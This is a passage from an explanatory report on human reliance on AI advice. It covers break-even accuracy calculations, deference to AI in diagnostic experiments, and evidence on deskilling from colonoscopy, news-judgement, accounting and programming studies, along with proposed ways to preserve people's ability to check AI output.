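The experiment doesn't prove that better judgment made the difference. That explanation relies on an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. Successful businesses might also have more money or customers, which would make good ideas easier to carry out. The researchers followed the businesses for only about two months after introducing the adviser, so some of the price cuts and advertising might have paid off later.

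### How accurate the AI has to be

Whether people benefit overall depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be its accuracy, *G* the average gain when it is right and *L* the average loss when it is wrong. The net effect is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is zero when

*p* = *L* / (*G* + *L*)

In the experiment in which lay people judged photographs of moles and melanomas, the AI was right on 10 of every 12. For those who read a language model's explanations, *G* was 13.4 percentage points and *L* was 21.1. The net gain was therefore about 7.7 points, and the break-even accuracy was about 61 percent. The same calculation for all four kinds of explanation gives:

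| What lay people saw | Net gain | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | 4.7 points | 63% |
| Heat map | 5.4 points | 62% |
| Similar photographs | 6.3 points | 61% |
| Language-model text | 7.7 points | 61% |

The break-even points are almost the same, although the gains and losses behind them differ greatly. This is what one would expect if people followed the AI indiscriminately. Suppose a user is right a share *a* of the time on her own, and switches to the AI's answer in a share *w* of the cases where they disagree. On a question with two options, she gains *w*(1 − *a*) when the AI is right, because she can improve only where she was wrong. She loses *wa* when it is wrong. The break-even accuracy is then

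*wa* / [*w*(1 − *a*) + *wa*] = *a*

Someone who follows the AI without telling good advice from bad benefits if it is more accurate than she is, no matter how often she follows it. The lay people were right 69.7 percent of the time on their own. Their break-even points were slightly below that, perhaps because they rejected some bad advice or because the photographs that misled the AI were also hard for them.

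A person who can recognise wrong advice can benefit from a less accurate AI than a person who can't. In the X-ray experiment with student and qualified radiographers, the break-even accuracy, above which the AI's advice helps more than it harms, works out at about 42 percent for the students and 23 percent for the qualified staff. This is one of the few comparisons that separate people by training and AI answers by correctness, but the figure for qualified staff depends on a loss of only about two decisions when the AI was wrong.

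These calculations assume that *G* and *L* stay the same as *p* changes, which is doubtful. As the AI improves, people may check less and the remaining errors may be harder to spot, so each error would do more harm. But the remaining errors may also occur in cases that people would have got wrong anyway, which would reduce *L*. The 61 percent figure is therefore not a prediction of what would happen with an AI that was right 61 percent of the time.

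### Who would lose if the AI got worse

Xu and colleagues also compared deferential lay people, who answered incorrectly in both cases where the AI was wrong, with everyone else. Without AI, the deferential people had been right 65.8 percent of the time and the others 72.5 percent, but with AI the two groups scored about the same.

If both groups averaged close to the overall 75.8 percent, people in each group got about 9.1 of the 12 photographs right. The deferential people got all of their correct answers on the ten photographs that the AI judged correctly. The others each got at least one of the two misjudged photographs right, so they averaged at most about 8.1 on the other ten. If each group kept the same accuracy on both kinds of photograph and the AI were right only half the time, the deferential people would score about 46 percent and the others at least 65 percent. Two groups can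 therefore score the same with an accurate AI even though one would do much worse than the other if the AI were less accurate.

The real difference is probably smaller, because with only two such photographs, people can count as deferential by chance. Those who counted as deferential had probably got more of the two wrong at the start, which could explain the initial gap of 6.7 points, or 0.8 of a photograph.

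### Should people defer to a more accurate AI?

If an AI rarely makes mistakes, someone who knows less than it does may do best by accepting all its answers. In the skin-image experiment, a person who always agreed with the AI would have been right 83.3 percent of the time, while lay people were right 75.8 percent of the time. Lay people lost more by rejecting the AI's correct answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones. The case for always accepting the AI's answers would be stronger if it were right 99 percent of the time.

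But this argument treats all mistakes as equally costly. The AI mainly helped lay people by reassuring them about harmless moles. That can save an unnecessary visit to a doctor, but a wrong assurance that a melanoma is harmless could be fatal. If a mistake caused by the AI costs *k* times as much as one it prevents, the break-even accuracy becomes

*kL* / (*G* + *kL*)

Here *k* is the harm of a mistake the AI's advice causes, divided by the harm of a mistake it prevents. For lay people who read the language model's text, the advice breaks even when the AI is 61 percent accurate if the two mistakes are equally harmful, 94 percent if *k* is 10 and over 99 percent if *k* is 100. The AI's actual accuracy was 83.3 percent, so its advice does more harm than good once *k* exceeds about 3.2. When the mistakes it prevents are the more serious ones, *k* is below 1 and the AI can be less accurate and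 still break even.

The user also needs to know how accurate the AI is on her question. Xu and colleagues found that their AI tended to do better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but struggled with atypical cases. Its overall accuracy would therefore mislead someone with an unusual mole, and she might need some knowledge of dermatology to realise that the mole was unusual. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe AI's abilities as a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. The consultants had no obvious sign that the brand case was beyond the AI's abilities.

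A novice can't easily measure an AI's accuracy with her own checks, and her guess can be far too high. Participants in the experiment with law-school problems thought ChatGPT alone would solve about 17.7 of the 20, but it solved 13.65. Someone who believed that estimate and could solve 15 without help would have expected to gain nearly three correct answers by copying ChatGPT, but she would have lost more than one.

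## Does routine reliance on AI weaken the ability to check it?

Relying on AI probably weakens people's ability to check it when they use it for work they haven't yet learned to do themselves. For experienced professionals, the evidence is mixed. Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI after their clinics introduced it, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. Most of this research tests how well people work without AI rather than whether they catch its mistakes, so conclusions about checking are partly inferred.

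### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrong

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, New England Journal of Medicine, 2025) warns teachers of medicine that handing complex reasoning to AI risks deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, never-skilling is the failure to develop an essential skill at all, and mis-skilling is the reinforcement of wrong behaviour by AI errors or biases. The terms are older than the article, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing them together.

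The faulty file-opening function from earlier illustrates all three. A programmer who no longer reviews code by hand may forget to ask who supplies the file path. A student who has always had AI write such functions may never learn to ask. Another student may have seen the faulty check so often in AI code that she takes it for the standard method. She might then flag a correct function because it looks unfamiliar. Mis-skilling can therefore raise a checker's false-alarm rate as well as lower her hit rate.

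Mis-skilling could also give many people the same blind spot. If a class learns a subject from one chatbot, its members may miss the same errors, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal them. So far there is little direct evidence of mis-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites clinicians who gave up correct judgments after wrong advice from an AI, but a clinician can do that once without learning anything false. Better evidence would be the same clinician repeating the AI's error weeks later, without the AI.

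Never-skilling can affect experienced people as well as students, because they also have new things to learn. A doctor with thirty years in practice still meets diseases she has never treated. If she lets an AI handle them from the start, she is in much the same position as a trainee.

### How the loss could feed on itself

Experts learn much of their skill from past cases with known outcomes. If an AI takes over most of the cases, an expert makes fewer decisions, gets less feedback on them and may become worse at recognising errors. If so, she will flag fewer of the AI's outputs and could easily conclude that the AI has improved. If she then trusts it more, she will make even fewer decisions herself.

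The illustrative expert from earlier flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of correct ones, and her AI is wrong 20 percent of the time. Suppose her hit rate falls without her knowing it, so that she still assumes the old rates when she estimates the AI's error rate:

| Her true hit rate | Outputs flagged per 100 | AI error rate she would infer | Wrong outputs accepted per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
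| 80% | 24 | 20% | 4 |
| 60% | 20 | 14% | 8 |
| 40% | 16 | 9% | 12 |

The AI hasn't changed, but in the last row it seems to make fewer than half as many errors as before, and she accepts three times as many wrong outputs. This loop is a hypothesis, and each study below tests only part of it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors who perform colonoscopies use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this rate at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The AI was on for some days and off for others, in random order, so the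 researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4 percent. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

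These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they can hardly have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. The doctors in Budzyń's study may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less thoroughly when there were none. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of knowledge, and it might be easier to reverse.

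The AI may also not have caused the decline. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warns against concluding that AI alone was the cause. All 19 doctors got the AI, so there was no comparison group to show whether the decline would have happened without it.

The patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

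With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent before they had any AI. This adds to the suspicion that the patients had changed, because a change in patients would lower the rate with and without AI, whereas careless searching should matter less when software is pointing out growths. However, the average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, as one would expect if the patients were similar and the doctors had begun to overlook less serious growths.

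The decline was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's decline could be due to chance. Rates also fell more at centres that started high. These groups might have fallen furthest because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain the overall decline only if the doctors as a whole had been unusually lucky in the first three months.

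Budzyń and colleagues point out that the decline, if real, could cause randomised trials to exaggerate the benefit of AI. These trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. But if the same doctors use AI for their other patients, their unaided results may be worse than they would have been before AI arrived.

### Studies in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial tested what happens once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. (Yuichi Mori worked on the Polish study too.) They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more:

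| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations before AI but 56 of its 476 after AI, which raised the group's average.

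Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have depended on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The Norwegian results rule out a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one.

The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their examinations before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average, and one might expect them to have improved in that time. AI could have prevented them from learning even if it didn't make them worse than when they started. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may have had little left to learn. A comparison group of trainees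 who never used AI would have helped to settle the question.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half of a hospital's endoscopy rooms and followed the results for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compares 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The detection rate in examinations without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates maintained them. However, doctors could have improved through ordinary experience over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

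A detection rate can also stay high while doctors miss the growths that matter most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny, mostly harmless growths. Patients were matched but not randomly assigned, so cancer may have been more common in the group examined without AI.

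People might even learn from using AI. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, mentions a report in which radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI. It also quotes Laurah Turner, an associate dean for AI in education, who says that this and the Polish study aren't really comparable because the participants, designs and specialties differ.

### Judging news and keeping accounts

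*The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an experiment on judging whether something is true, a task closer to checking an AI's answers. Over four weeks, 67 people in the MIT Media Lab study judged pairs of headlines and images. A chatbot made them 21 percent more accurate at detecting fake news while they used it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study.

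Roughly a quarter of the participants said they felt they were improving, even as their performance declined. This fits the idea that people can lose the ability to check without noticing. The researchers classed about a fifth of the participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually stopped judging for themselves and began to accept what the chatbot told them.

The size of the drop is surprising, because four weeks of occasional chatbot use seems too little to undo what people learned from a lifetime of reading news. The participants may have grown bored, or the later items may have been harder. A group that judged the same items for four weeks without a chatbot would show how much of the decline was due to AI, but Conner-Simons doesn't mention one. The researchers had only about 50 validated news items.

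People can lose much more skill over a longer period. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a report first published in Nature, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software didn't use AI, but that hardly matters here, because the accountants lost their skills by no longer doing the work. An accountant who can't do a calculation herself will also find it hard to tell whether a program has done it correctly.

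### Engineers learning a new library

Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling, because researchers can give people something new to learn and randomly decide who gets AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports such an experiment, run at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers asked 52 software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a set of ready-made functions) for programs that do several things at once. Nearly all the engineers had at least four years of coding experience, but none had used Trio.

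Everyone had up to 35 minutes and could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write correct solutions to both tasks. Afterwards they all took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.010).

According to InfoQ (2026), the gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. Some people spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

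Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them. A failing program gives quick outcome feedback, and an engineer who works out why it failed learns something about Trio. The group with AI had fewer failures to learn from when the assistant supplied working code.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant. Average quiz scores for three of them were between 24 and 39 percent. The Decoder reports that people who handed over all the coding finished fastest but scored 39 percent. Those who started on their own and gradually handed over more scored about the same, and those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors scored lowest.

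In the other three, averages ranged from 65 to 86 percent, about the same as in the group without AI or better. Some of these engineers asked only about concepts, some asked for explanations along with the code, and others had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. But they chose these methods themselves. Engineers who ask for explanations may be more curious or more able, and might have scored well anyway.

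The trial was a single session followed immediately by a quiz, so it can't show how much either group would remember a month later. Participants also had instructions to finish as fast as they could. That is realistic for some jobs, but it probably encouraged people to accept the AI's code without studying it.

### Answers, hints and explanations

Other trials suggest that the effect depends on whether people ask AI to do the work or to explain it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several. In one by Fan and colleagues, 117 people wrote essays, and those who used ChatGPT wrote better ones but learned no more about the subject. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI improved people's immediate work but worsened their later work without it. The harm was enough to move an average person down to about the 34th percentile, and it was concentrated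 among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect. Among 211 people, those who had access to an AI assistant scored higher on a later supervised test taken without it, by enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

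Here too, the participants decided how to use the AI, so the difference between explanations and solutions is weaker evidence than the overall results. Assigning people to different versions of the AI is a stronger test. Bastani and colleagues did this in school mathematics, comparing a chatbot without guardrails to one with guardrails meant to help students learn without giving them the answers. Their main conclusion is the title of their 2025 paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

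### Unaided work and checking are different skills

Someone who works well alone may still be bad at checking an AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it, a drop that a test of unaided skill would not have revealed.

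The reverse is also possible, because people may lose a skill only where the AI makes up for it. Suppose 100 patients have adenomas and the AI marks the adenomas in 90 of them. A doctor who used to find 80 percent on her own now finds 63 percent, the same proportional decline as in Poland. If she has got worse at finding every kind of adenoma, she and the AI together will miss about four of the 100 patients, up from two. If she has got worse only at finding those the AI marks, they will still miss two, even though her unaided detection rate has fallen just as far.

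The debugging questions in the Trio quiz come closest to testing the ability to check AI output, since a person who can't find a fault in a short program is unlikely to find one in an AI's code. But people taking the quiz knew which questions were about errors, while a reviewer at work doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

Abdulnour and colleagues mention a study that tested error detection, in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. The study doesn't show whether using AI had made the students worse at catching errors. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to work with or without AI for some months, then have all of them check a set of correct and incorrect AI outputs. Comparing the two groups' hit rates and false-alarm rates would show whether relying on AI had weakened their ability to check it.

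### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Some lost skills may not matter. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes fears in the 1960s that calculators in schools would ruin children's mathematics. Those fears proved unfounded because schools protected the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image for polyps may spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths need treatment. Her patients could be better off even if she finds fewer polyps without AI.

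But calculators are almost never wrong, so people rarely need the skill to catch their mistakes. If a checker's hit rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, as in the table above, the AI's error rate must fall by two-thirds to keep more errors from getting through. AI systems may well improve that much, but without outcome feedback the checker can't tell whether they have.

Van de Sande and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading. Shen and Tamkin suggest which skills those are in programming. They consider remembering the exact syntax of functions less important now, and they left code writing out of their quiz, partly because an AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors. They tested debugging, code reading and understanding of concepts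 because people need these skills to supervise an AI. The engineers who had used AI did worse on them.

In some work, the skill needed for checking is nearly the same as the skill the AI replaces. Sánchez contrasts a mark on a colonoscopy image, which a doctor can check by looking at that spot, with a diagnosis, which she can check only by going through much of the same reasoning needed to make it. A doctor who has given up diagnosing therefore can't keep a separate ability to check diagnoses. Even in colonoscopy, the doctor still has to search the whole bowel to find growths the AI failed to mark.

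### Keeping the ability to check

The remedy doctors propose most often is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. In a letter printed alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for such sessions in the training of new endoscopists, along with formal tests of competence. Neither letter reports a trial of these proposals. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

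The Polish results give some reason to doubt that AI-free practice preserves skill. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, which is far more AI-free practice than most training schemes would offer. If AI caused the decline, this practice didn't prevent it. In the Japanese study, however, where half of the rooms had no AI, unaided detection did not decline.

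Working without AI may not be enough to maintain the ability to check it if nobody tells people what they missed. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually gets no feedback, so she can't learn from the mistake. She might learn more if she examined the patient alone and then ran the AI on a recording to see whether it marked anything she had missed. This would catch only the misses that the AI can detect, so an experienced colleague would also have to review some recordings.

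Another approach is to change how the AI responds. In the MIT experiment, people later did better on their own if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions instead of telling them the answer, although this slowed them down at first. Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, calls it "a trade-off between speed and effort". A medical student has good reason to accept the slower method, but a doctor with a full waiting room may not, and would probably switch to a chatbot that simply answers.

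Teachers could also directly train the ability to check AI output. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes knowing how AI works from being able to judge a particular output against evidence, guidelines and one's own reasoning. It argues that being able to judge outputs protects people most directly against never-skilling and mis-skilling. This fits the trial described earlier, in which wrong advice misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. However, the trial didn't test whether training people to judge outputs would have worked better.

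The planted errors described earlier as a way to measure a hit rate could also train people, if they were then shown which ones they had missed. Unlike routine work, this would give them both practice and outcome feedback. A hospital or law firm that repeated the exercise every year could also see whether its staff were getting worse at catching errors. It would have to start before the experts who write the errors had lost the skill themselves.
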